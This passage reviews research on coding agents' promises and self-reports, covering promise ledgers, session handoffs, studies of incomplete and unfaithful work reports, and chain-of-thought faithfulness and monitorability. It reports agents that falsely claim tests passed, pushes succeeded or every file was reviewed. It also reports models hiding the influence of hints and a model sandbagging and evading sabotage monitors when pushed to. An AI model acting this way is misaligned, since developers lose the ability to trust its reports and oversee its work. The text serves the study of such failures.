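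A coding agent gains nothing by leaving a flag in place. The closest thing it has to an incentive to break its promise is a conflict with the new task, for instance if removing the flag makes a test fail and the developer wants the tests to pass. The agent might then leave the flag because the current request seems more important. To see whether agents do this, researchers would need to give them their own earlier promises and tasks that conflict with those promises.

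Shi and colleagues also had another model rate the reasoning behind more than 20,000 broken promises. For most of the nine models, most of that reasoning showed little or no recognition that a promise was involved. The written reasoning may omit some of the models' actual reasons. Even so, a broken promise does not prove that the agent chose to break it, and a developer who searches the agent's reasoning for an admission will often find none.

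### A promise ledger

A developer can deal with storage and forgetting together by keeping a promise ledger, a file that lists every open promise and that the harness loads at the start of each session. An entry for the flag might look like this, with an invented name for the flag:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Wording | "Next session, I will remove the temporary flag that switches on the new code." |
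| Owner | The next agent session that edits the search code |
| Trigger | That session starts |
| Evidence of completion | No file contains `use_search_cache`, and the integration tests pass |
| Status | Pending |
| Deadline and release | Due before that session ends; only the developer can cancel it |

The wording and the original record stay as the agent first wrote them. A script can use the evidence field to check the result by searching the code to see whether the flag is still there.

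*Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (2026) describes a similar store for small language models. Each entry holds a trigger, an action and a status (pending, done or canceled). Ordinary program code manages the entries, and the model only makes the judgments that require reading, such as whether an event matches a trigger. A promise ledger also needs the status "broken". Without it, an overdue promise can stay "pending" indefinitely, with no record that the agent missed it.

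The ledger should go into the agent's context in full. In *TriggerBench*, GPT-4.1 scored 60.0% overall with the whole conversation in context and 51.6% when it was given past messages retrieved by search. The search often missed the relevant remark because the remark shared no words with the trigger. A memory system that always kept important facts in context scored 62.3%. Similarly, if a session began with "make the login page faster", a search would be unlikely to retrieve a note about a search flag.

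Showing the agent the list may not be enough, since this helped little in *PM-Bench*. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a stronger version for the same test. Before the agent acts, a separate call to the model compares the pending intentions with the current scene. The software then adds a "DUE NOW" line for each match, and a "STILL DUE" line at the next step if the agent has not acted. For a trigger as simple as the start of a session, a script could add the line without a model. A hook could also keep the session from ending until every due promise has a new status.

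### Handoffs under GovZero

GovZero, part of gzkit, is a set of rules for coding agents that covers Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot. It uses a handoff document to pass commitments from one session to the next. An agent must write a handoff when it stops with work unfinished, when it switches to work under a different architecture decision, or when a person asks for one.

The handoff has seven required sections. Before saving it, software checks that every section is present and free of placeholder text, that the files the handoff mentions exist, and that it contains no passwords or other secrets. Each handoff must link to the previous one for the same architecture decision, so a later session can follow the chain back. The chain can hold at most 20 documents, with a warning at five.

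gzkit also sets rules for the session that picks up the work. If the handoff is less than 24 hours old, the agent can continue directly. Up to 72 hours, it can continue with caution. After that, a person must confirm that the handoff is still valid, and many new commits can trigger this requirement sooner. The agent must not silently discard the handoff. Before starting new work, it has to state how old the document is, how long the chain is, and what the first next step is.

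The flag promise could still be forgotten. The speed-up is finished, so the agent might mark the task complete, and the rule about unfinished work would then not require a handoff. If the agent did write one and listed the flag third, the next session would only have to acknowledge the first step. The automatic checks can detect whether a section has text, but not whether the agent has left out a promise. A ledger avoids these problems because each promise has its own entry, which stays open until someone closes it, whether or not the task is complete. gzkit gives no figures on how often agents follow the handoff rules.

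### When a different session inherits the promise

The session that reads the ledger did not make the promise, and it may run on a different company's model. Under the theory that Tang and colleagues draw on, one agent cannot directly commit another to an action. If "I" in the promise means the session that wrote it, that session promised something only another session could do.

One solution is to treat the promise as owed by a role, filled by whichever agent is working on the code. Similarly, if a company's employee agrees a delivery date and then leaves, the customer can still expect the delivery, because the company owes it and will assign someone else. For coding agents, the developer provides this continuity by loading the ledger into every session and instructing the agent to deal with the promises in it. The developer's current instruction then binds the new session, and the old promise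 specifies what was agreed.

The new session should not necessarily carry out every entry automatically. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running over long periods, describes a stored trigger as a commitment that needs current authority when it fires. An action that a user authorised last week may no longer be allowed. In the flag example, a colleague might have started using the flag to turn off the new search code on machines with little memory. Removing the flag as promised would then break the colleague's setup.

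Before acting, the agent in the new session therefore needs to check that the trigger has occurred, that the developer still wants the change, and that it has permission to make it. If it is unsure about any of these, it should ask. It should not cancel the entry itself, because only the developer can release the agent from the promise.

Changing the model can also change how likely an agent is to keep its promises. The mixed results from *PM-Bench* suggest that a ledger format that works well with one model may do little for its replacement. The ledger should therefore record which model made each promise and which one closed it. Otherwise, a developer who sees many broken promises cannot tell whether one model promises too much or another fails to follow through.

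## How complete and accurate are agents' reports on their own work?

If an agent marks the flag promise "done" in the ledger without removing the flag, later sessions will have no reason to look at it again. The ledger and the self-audit both depend on how well agents describe their own work. A description can fail by leaving out something the reader needed to know or by making an unfaithful claim, meaning one that the records contradict or do not support. Researchers have measured both failures, though mostly in ordinary closing reports rather than in audits written against an earlier record.

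### How much of the work a report mentions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the plans, logs and reports in SWE-chat, the public collection of real coding sessions. Since prose and tool calls are hard to compare directly, they sorted every planned step, logged action and claim into six types, including reading, writing and executing (running a command). This gave each session up to three sequences of types: a plan *P*, a log *L* and a report *R*.

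Their first measure, divergence, shows how far the agent departed from its plan:

$$\text{Divergence} = 1 - \frac{LCS(P, L)}{|P|}$$

Here |*P*| is the number of planned steps, and *LCS* is the length of the longest series of step types that appears in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. Divergence is 0 if the log contains every planned step type in the planned order, and 1 if it contains none of them.

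Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

$$\text{Omission} = 1 - \frac{\text{logged actions that match a claim}}{\text{all logged actions}}$$

The repair index shows whether the report looks more like the plan or more like the log:

$$\text{Repair} = \frac{LCS(R, P)}{|R|} - \frac{LCS(R, L)}{|R|}$$

A positive value means that the report is closer to the plan. An invented session shows how the three work:

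| Record | Content | Sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Read the parser, correct it, run the tests | read, write, execute |
| Log | Two file reads and two edits | read, read, write, write |
| Report | "I corrected the parser and ran the tests." | write, execute |

The agent never ran the tests, so the log contains two of the three planned steps and divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. Only one of the four logged actions matches a claim, so omission is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The plan contains the report's whole sequence and the log contains half of it, so repair is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the agent had run the tests, repair would be 0.

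Of the 5,851 sessions used, 5,115 had both a usable report and a log. On average, the report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions.

The low coverage overstates the problem because the method matches each claim to at most one action. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, and four claims can cover no more than 7% of 59 actions. "I updated all twelve handlers" would count as a single action, even though it describes twelve. A report could only score well by listing every file the agent opened, and few developers would read it.

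In sessions where the developer later changed or deleted the agent's code, omission was 1.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 0.6 to 2.5. This differs slightly from the paper's abstract, which states that omission did not depend on whether a session later needed human correction. The difference is probably real but far too small to use as a warning. Nearly all reports leave out a lot, so a developer cannot tell from an incomplete report that something is wrong.

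### Reports that drift toward the plan

In the 2,646 sessions with both a plan and a log, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps, but developers were no more likely to correct the code when an agent had departed from its plan.

Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median repair index was exactly zero, so reports were not generally closer to the plan than to the log. But the index rose as divergence rose, with a correlation of 0.55. Reports were typically a little closer to the log when agents followed their plans exactly, and tended to resemble the abandoned plan when agents departed furthest from it.

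This result is worrying for self-audits because an agent rereads its plan just before writing one, and having the plan fresh in its context might make the drift worse. Requiring a log entry for every mark might counteract it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested neither possibility, since the sessions in SWE-chat had no such requirement.

Part of the correlation may also come from how the measures are built. A log with few types of action will match less of the plan, which raises divergence, and less of the report, which raises repair. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich adjusted for the lengths of all three sequences and the effect barely shrank, but a long log can still lack variety. The measures are also coarse. An agent that planned to edit one file and edited a different one counts as not having diverged, because both steps are "write".

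### What agents can answer but do not report

Counting mentions gives a routine file read the same weight as a serious warning. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead measured what a reader could learn from the reports. The study, CTXGAP, used 37 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The agent completed each task in four stages: investigating without editing, writing a fix, testing it and reporting, and assessing the remaining risks.

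At the end of each stage, a model went through the full execution record and wrote questions about what had happened, such as which attempts had failed and what risks the agent had found. The same model then tried to answer these questions from different material. Separately, the researchers put the questions to a copy of the agent as it stood at that moment. A judge gave full, partial or no credit for each of 4,799 questions:

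| Who answered | Material | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A reader | The user's instructions and all the agent's reports so far | 52.0% |
| A reader | Everything the terminal had displayed | 73.6% |
| A reader | The full execution record | 92.7% |
| The agent | Its own context | 93.6% |

Good work did not ensure an informative report. In the 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed that the agent had fixed the bug, the reader of the reports still scored 34.8 points below the reader of the full record at the end of the task.

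In one task on Django, a framework for building websites, the agent noticed that its work could cause a server error for certain custom user accounts. If a user changed their password and then visited the site from another device, the site could return the error instead of logging them out. The agent's progress reports did not explain this, so a developer relying on them would not have known to test it.

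Many of the 4,799 questions concern details a supervisor doesn't need. To see whether this explained the gap, Xu and colleagues had two models label a sample of 200 questions by whether the answer would help someone supervise the work. On the 125 that both models labeled relevant, the gap was 36.1 points, not much smaller than the overall 40.7. No developers checked these labels, so they may not match what supervisors actually need.

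CTXGAP offers some support for self-audits. The agents could answer almost everything when someone asked a pointed question, so the information missing from their reports was still available. Filling in a self-audit form also means answering pointed questions, because the agent must state what happened to each commitment.

Knowing what to ask is difficult. The model that wrote the questions had access to the full record, which showed that there was something to find. The Django developer would have needed to suspect the problem to ask about password changes and second devices. A pre-commitment record supplies questions in advance, but only about what the agent foresaw. General questions such as "What could still go wrong?" may not be enough, because the agents in CTXGAP had a stage for assessing remaining risks, and the 34.8-point gap was measured after that stage.

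Reports often mentioned an event but left out details that readers needed. Two people examined 195 facts that readers had failed to recover from the reports. They estimated that the report mentioned the matter without enough detail in 55% to 59% of cases and did not mention it at all in 34% to 42%. For example, one report referred to a fake `psql` test (`psql` is a database program) but did not name the two test scripts the agent had written or explain what each one did, so a reader could not answer a question about them.

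Xu and colleagues then added material to reports for 99 facts of this kind. A bare mention had no detectable effect on the score (−0.2 points). Adding evidence from the execution record raised the score 18.9 points above that of a bare mention. The size of that gain is partly artificial, because the correct answers guided the choice of evidence. Still, readers probably learn little from an audit line reading "tests: done" and more from one that cites the command and its result.

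Better writing alone recovered only some of the loss. When a model that had seen the full record rewrote the reports at their original length, scores rose by about 8 points. Telling it to target the information supervisors were likely to miss gave no clear extra benefit.

### False reports that developers notice

A false claim can persuade the reader to stop checking, rather than just leaving them uninformed as an omission does. The largest set of complaints about false claims comes from Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They combined SWE-chat with a second public collection, for 20,574 sessions in total, and used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Of 16,118 such episodes, 22.58% involved an inaccurate account of the agent's own work. The only two more common complaints were that the agent had violated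 an explicit instruction and that it had misread what the developer wanted.

Typically, the agent said that a feature worked or that an upload had succeeded, and the developer replied that this was not true. In 27.56% of the episodes with an inaccurate account, the agent had also violated an instruction. For example, it reported meeting a condition the developer had set when it had not. The equivalent in a self-audit would be a broken commitment marked "kept".

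Inaccurate accounts made up a growing share of the complaints between February 2025 and April 2026, but agents' reports were not necessarily getting worse. The overall rate of complaints fell during the same period, so complaints about inaccurate accounts may not have become more frequent. The increase in their share was also not statistically significant when Tang and colleagues analyzed code editor and terminal agents separately. Terminal sessions became more common over the period and had a higher share of these complaints, which may explain part of the rise.

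All of these figures count only problems that a developer noticed and complained about in the chat. They miss cases where the developer fixed the code without complaining or believed the agent's report.

### A lenient judge

Counting the false claims that nobody complained about requires comparing each report with its log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to do this with simple text matching and a model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Text matching settled 45.2% of the claims, mainly ones that named a file or command. For nearly all of the rest, the model judged whether any logged action supported the claim. By this method, 35.3% of claims had no support.

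A human coder then checked 99 of the model's verdicts. The model had accepted 67% of these claims, but the coder accepted only 36%. The two agreed 56% of the time, compared with about 45% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.185. The model accepted 37 claims that the coder did not, while the coder accepted only 7 that the model did not.

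Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore treat the 35.3% as a lower bound and base no conclusions on it. The omission figures are safer because a lenient judge can only overcount the actions a report mentions, so true omission is at least as high as they measured.

The claims that the human coder rejected are easy to miss. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after running several commands that only searched the test files for text. Another reported pushing its changes to the shared repository, but its log showed a command to check the repository's status and no command to push. A reader skimming either log could miss the error because the agent had run related commands.

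### Unfaithful claims in 435 reports

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), one researcher checked 435 reports from SWE-chat, each from a different session, against the records that preceded them, and another verified the results. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and two or more in 100.

Yang and colleagues counted a claim as unfaithful only if they had evidence against it or could identify where it went beyond the records. The lack of a test was not enough on its own. They left claims they could not settle out of the count, so the true share in this sample may be higher. They also caution that the 37.24% describes their sample, not SWE-chat as a whole.

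To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, they used a different set of cases. They started from the complaints that Tang and colleagues had collected and kept those in which the agent admitted the problem after the user challenged it. This gave 339 claims that they could classify, in four categories:

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | After passing 225 tests, an agent pushed its work and reported "Done", but the push had gone to the wrong repository. |
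| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 items on a to-do list that contained ten. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio function for a silent recording without ruling out other causes. |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported that a new version was running well, but the health check was for the old version. |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong in two categories. Yang and colleagues divided the four categories into eleven subtypes, three of which concern overstated success. The most common of the three, with 110 claims, is reporting a job as complete when a required part is missing. In another 71 claims, the code failed under a condition it was supposed to handle. In the remaining 56, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing worked. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in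 for the real program, saw it start in 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that it would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

The real proportions may differ, since this set includes only claims that drew a complaint. Users soon find out when a feature does not work, but they are less likely to notice that a count is wrong or that the agent's explanation of a bug was a guess. Overstated success may therefore make up a smaller share of the false claims that nobody catches.

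Most of these agents had done real work, which makes their claims harder to dismiss. The 225 tests did pass, and the plugin started in 19 milliseconds in a limited test. Yang and colleagues suggest that the plugin report should have given that result and listed startup in the real program as unchecked. In a self-audit, the limited test would count as a commitment kept, and startup in the real program as one not yet tested.

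Resolving a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.6 minutes, because a few long disputes raised the averages.

### FaithDetector

Yang and colleagues used the categories to build FaithDetector, which checks reports automatically using GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model. FaithDetector receives a report and the session's records up to that point, but not what the user said afterwards. It picks out the claims it can check, compares each with the records, and returns a verdict with the evidence.

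For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. They scored both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports they had checked by hand:

| Measure | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

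An F1 score combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages the scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. FaithDetector's macro-F1 is higher than its F1 score for unfaithful claims because it is very good at recognising faithful ones. It missed about one unfaithful claim in eight, and about one in eleven of the claims it flagged was faithful.

In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down, but the code used a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught this error, and the simple request did not. FaithDetector also flagged an agent's claim that an installation command had created a particular file, because the agent had not checked for the file afterwards. The human annotators accepted that claim because the command normally creates the file.

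The improvement over the simple request may not come from the categories, because FaithDetector also had more detailed instructions for extracting and checking claims, and the experiment did not test the categories and instructions separately. FaithDetector's results are also hard to compare with those of the lenient judge in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study, because GPT-6 Astra is a much stronger model than Claude Haiku 4.5, and Haiku judged only the claims that text matching could not settle. Still, both results suggest that developers who use one model to review another's reports should first compare a sample of the reviewing model's verdicts with a person's.

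### Claiming to have read every file

In real sessions, it is often unclear exactly what the agent was supposed to do. To avoid this problem, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) built a test called OverclaimBench, described in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents to review a set of files in five scenarios, such as a security audit of a billing service and a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. The files always fitted within the model's context window, and the instructions asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review.

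The researchers used tool-call records to work out which files each agent had opened. They counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it had appeared in the agent's context. Even by this lenient standard, the agent left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

That is poor work but not yet a false report, since the agent could admit the gap. In 19.6% of the incomplete runs, it did. In 52.8% it falsely claimed to have reviewed everything, and in the remaining 27.5% it did not disclose the gap. The table shows five of the twelve models:

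| Model | Opened every file | Incomplete runs: admitted the gap | Incomplete runs: did not disclose it | Incomplete runs: claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.0% | 41.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.0% | 24.5% | 1.9% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 5.1% | 37.3% | 57.6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18.0% | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40.0% | 35.0% | 13.3% | 51.7% |
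| All twelve models | 32.1% | 19.6% | 27.5% | 52.8% |

Grok 4.6 rarely claimed to have done a full review, but it usually didn't mention the files it had skipped. Counting only explicit falsehoods would therefore make it look like the most honest model here, even though the omissions would give a developer the same wrong impression as a false claim of a full review.

The false claims hid missed defects. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that had opened every file missed 32.4% of them, while agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2%. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their users at least knew that the review was incomplete. These figures combine scenarios of different difficulty; for example, agents admitted gaps more often in the proof review, where the defects were also harder to find.

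Splitting the work among several agents did not make the reports accurate. In another 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers either required or forbade the main agent to pass parts of the review to subagents. More runs covered every file with subagents, but when one of these runs still left a gap, the final report concealed it in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the reviews long and demanding, partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behavior, so these rates are not estimates for everyday coding. Such claims should occur mainly when a task is tedious and complete work is hard to tell from partial work.

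OverclaimBench and CTXGAP seem to disagree about whether asking agents about their work produces accurate reports. Agents in CTXGAP answered 93.6% of questions correctly, while most agents in OverclaimBench gave a misleading account of an incomplete review even when asked to explain its scope. The form of the request may explain the difference. CTXGAP asked agents specific questions one at a time, whereas OverclaimBench asked for a general description as part of a longer report. If so, a self-audit should list each file in scope with the log entry that shows the agent opening it. Neither study tested this, and a script could produce the same list from the log without asking the agent.

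### Why another count is only 1.8%

A separate analysis of SWE-chat found severe overselling in only 1.8% of sessions. It does not contradict the 37.24% from Yang and colleagues, because the two measured different things:

| Study | Unit | What qualifies | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe-overselling analysis | Whole session | A misleading claim that is flagrant or has serious consequences | Claude Opus 5, with GPT-5.6 Sol challenging severe verdicts | 1.8% |
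| Yang and colleagues | One report per session | Any claim that the records contradict or do not support | One researcher, with another verifying | 37.24% |
| Tang and colleagues | Developer objection | The objection concerns the agent's account of its work | GPT-5.4 | 22.58% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Run with an unopened file | The agent claims a full review or does not disclose the gap | Tool-call records and Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.4% |

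The threshold for severity probably accounts for most of the difference. A claim counted as severe if it concealed something like untested code in production, an action that was hard to undo, or a security flaw. It also counted if the agent's conduct was flagrant, such as inventing test results or repeating a false claim after the user had caught it. Yang and colleagues would classify the wrong to-do count as an unfaithful claim, but it would fall far short of severe. One agent listed a menu link under "Verified working" when it had no way to view the page, and the analysis classed this as overselling but not as severe.

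The judging process also favored verdicts of "not severe". The first model had to mark a case as not severe unless the transcript clearly showed otherwise. When it marked a case as severe, the second model argued against that verdict and could overturn it. This reduces false accusations but misses some real cases.

The difference in unit should have had the opposite effect. The judge in the 1.8% analysis looked at every message to the user in a session, while Yang and colleagues looked at one report per session. More text means more chances to find a false claim, so with equal thresholds the 1.8% figure should have been the higher of the two.

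The 37.24% figure is relevant to a developer deciding whether to believe every line of a report. The 1.8% figure is more relevant to the risk of a serious incident. At that rate, someone who runs 20 sessions a week would have a severe case about once every three weeks.

### Error or deception

These percentages don't measure how often agents lie. An agent that wrongly writes that the tests pass may have misread the output, assumed that its fix worked, or chosen to hide a failure, and the sentence would be the same in each case. Yang and colleagues count such a claim as unfaithful whatever the reason, and Smyth and colleagues designed their definition to avoid having to infer intent.

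OverclaimBench weakens one innocent explanation, that the agent had no way of knowing, because the record of which files it had opened was in its context. But models often fail to use information they have, as GPT-4o did in the *TriggerBench* experiments. An agent might likewise write "I reviewed all the files" without checking that record.

A later admission also doesn't show that the agent knew about the problem at the time. In one case that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent reported that it had fixed a database that was missing its tables. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent looked at its code again only after this, and discovered that it had been throwing away every database command, so it could not have reported the mistake earlier.

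Better evidence of deception would be written reasoning in which the agent acknowledges that a check failed, followed by a message saying that it passed. The judge in the 1.8% analysis looked for this, but the 1.8% also includes cases that were severe only because of their consequences and cases in which the agent invented something without any sign of knowing it. In one session, a broken tool for asking the user questions returned sixteen blank answers, and after each one the agent recorded a specific decision that the user had supposedly made. When the user asked where the decisions had come from, the agent said it had made them up, but its reasoning during the session had also described the user as having chosen each option.

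Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways that training could produce false reports without any plan to deceive. People or models that grade an agent's work may give higher marks to a confident report than to one that admits a gap. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always finished them, so nothing taught the agents to distinguish finishing a task from saying they had. They did not test either explanation.

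What a developer can do about incomplete or inaccurate reports depends on their cause. If an agent has lost track of its work, showing it the relevant log entries should improve its next report. If it has learned that convincing reports earn approval, the same feedback might teach it which claims people check.

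## Does the written record show the agent's real reasoning?

To find out why an agent made a change or wrote a misleading report, a developer would naturally look at the reasons it gave. Reasons are harder to check than the other claims in a record. Suppose an agent rewrites part of a search program and also raises the time limit on one of the tests from one second to five. Its record might contain these entries:

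| Kind of claim | Entry | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | "I raised the time limit in `tests/test_search.py` to five seconds." | Read the action log |
| What it expected | "The test will pass in the next 20 runs." | Run the test 20 times |
| Why it chose | "The old limit made the test fail at random on slow machines." | Neither the log nor the test runs can settle it |

The agent may have raised the limit to stop false alarms, or because its new code is slow and the test would otherwise fail. The edit, the log entry and the 20 passes would look the same in both cases.

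The developer could run the test on the old code under the old limit. If it sometimes fails, the agent has described a real problem. But the agent might still have raised the limit to hide its slow code and used the random failures as an excuse. The extra runs can show that the stated reason is a good one without showing that the agent acted on it.

### Planting a reason

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train "reasoning models" to produce long ones. The reasons in a pre-commitment record are a separate text that the agent writes for the user. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) calls a chain of thought faithful if it accurately states the factors that influenced the output. By this definition, a clear and correct argument is unfaithful if something else produced the answer.

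Researchers usually cannot directly observe the factors that influence a model's answer, so they add a known one to the prompt. Young recounts that in 2023, Turpin and colleagues added cues such as an answer supposedly favored by an expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them.

Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models in its 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, which Young also describes. The researchers added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, the chain of thought acknowledged it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so length is not evidence of faithfulness. In a separate test, models learned through reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results)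 to exploit hints for reward, but their chains of thought mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the design with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with each type of hint, all pointing to the same wrong answer. Only cases where the model switched to that answer counted:

$$\text{Faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{switched answers whose chain of thought acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switched answers}}$$

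There were 10,276 switches, and the overall rate was 69.7%. It ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no strong relationship to model size. It also varied by hint:

| Hint | Acknowledged, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by keywords and a panel of models |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favors this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
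| Hidden data labels it as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods disagree even about which hint models acknowledged least, and nobody labeled a sample by hand to check which was right. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's, but Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment, so the higher score isn't evidence that models have become more faithful.

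The "earlier conversation" hint is the most relevant to pre-commitment records, because an agent that rereads its plan also sees what it previously chose. It might stick with a weak approach because it chose it earlier, then justify it on technical grounds. If Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts are right, models often don't mention this kind of influence.

Models may be more open about misconduct. In another experiment that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This fits the Epistemic Agent experiment, in which agents usually disclosed their cheating in the reasons they were required to give.

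A model can also acknowledge a hint in its chain of thought but not in its answer. Using a rough keyword search, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this gap as models suppressing what they recognise internally. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked them to select an answer, not to explain what had influenced them. In either case, a pre-commitment record is more like the final answer than the chain of thought, because it is also written for the user. A developer with access to the chain of thought should therefore keep that as well as the record.

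Some researchers object to judging faithfulness by whether a model mentions a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A mention can also mislead, because the hint may have had no effect on the model's reasoning. Hint tests measure whether a model discloses one known influence, not whether its whole explanation is true.

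### Can a monitor still use the chain of thought?

A person or model monitoring an agent needs to see only enough of its reasoning to notice a problem. Researchers call written reasoning monitorable when it shows that much. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) scored two parts of monitorability: whether a person can follow the reasoning, and whether the text contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Several leading models scored highly on difficult benchmarks. But a clear, complete argument for an answer would score well on both measures even if the model had chosen the answer because of a hint. The researchers caution that their method does not test models trying to evade a monitor.

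OpenAI ran tests of that kind on GPT-6 Astra, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The model's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decline "substantial".

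These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do rather than what it usually does. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is encouraging, but if the flags depended partly on reading the chain of thought, some of the drop could reflect Astra's reasoning being harder to monitor. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

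Future models may write down less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly before producing each word. Several safety experts feared that other companies would extend the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all.

### Has the agent already decided?

Researchers can also examine a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text, instead of relying on what it writes. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) used these states to look for signs that an agent had settled on an approach before it finished.

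They had Llama-3.1-70B answer 100 questions by searching for documents, with ten runs per question and some randomness in each run. At the end of the fourth step, they took a hidden state of 8,192 numbers from the middle of the network. They then compared every pair of runs on the same question:

$$\text{Similarity} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(\mathbf{h}_i, \mathbf{h}_j)$$

Here *n* is the number of runs and **h**<sub>i</sub> is the hidden state in run *i*. The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction. For each question, the researchers also measured how much the number of steps varied between runs by dividing its standard deviation by its mean.

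Questions with more similar hidden states had less variable runs, with a correlation of −0.35. Runs varied about a quarter as much for the 25% of questions with the most similar states as for those with the least similar. Mehta and Datta found this result by scanning 55 combinations of step and layer, but it held after a correction for that search. The same pattern appeared in two other models and on a second set of questions.

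This does not prove that the agent had made a decision by step four. If the agent reads the same documents in two runs, its hidden states and behavior will naturally be similar. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted the variation better (−0.63), and once the researchers accounted for it, the link with hidden states disappeared. On hard questions there was no link (−0.02). Adding neutral filler text to the prompt raised hidden-state similarity from 0.922 to 0.979 without making the runs more uniform. Because the measure compares separate runs, it cannot show whether the agent stuck to an early decision within a run.

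Stable behavior can also be wrong. Average similarity was 0.903 for questions the agent mostly answered correctly and 0.932 for questions where it kept giving the same wrong answer. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

The measure may still help developers flag tasks likely to produce variable behavior for closer review. From three unfinished runs per question, Mehta and Datta could predict which questions would produce such behavior, with an AUROC of 0.81. But the method requires repeated runs and access to the model's internals, and they did not test it on code. Even if it worked on code, it would indicate that an agent had settled on an approach, but not why.

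### Can models observe their own states?

When a developer asks an agent for its reasons, the agent may need to detect something about its own processing to answer truthfully. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether models can do this at Anthropic. He recorded the internal pattern associated with a word such as "dust", added it to the model's activations (its hidden states) during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

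At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. It also described how the thoughts felt, but Lindsey warns it may have invented these details.

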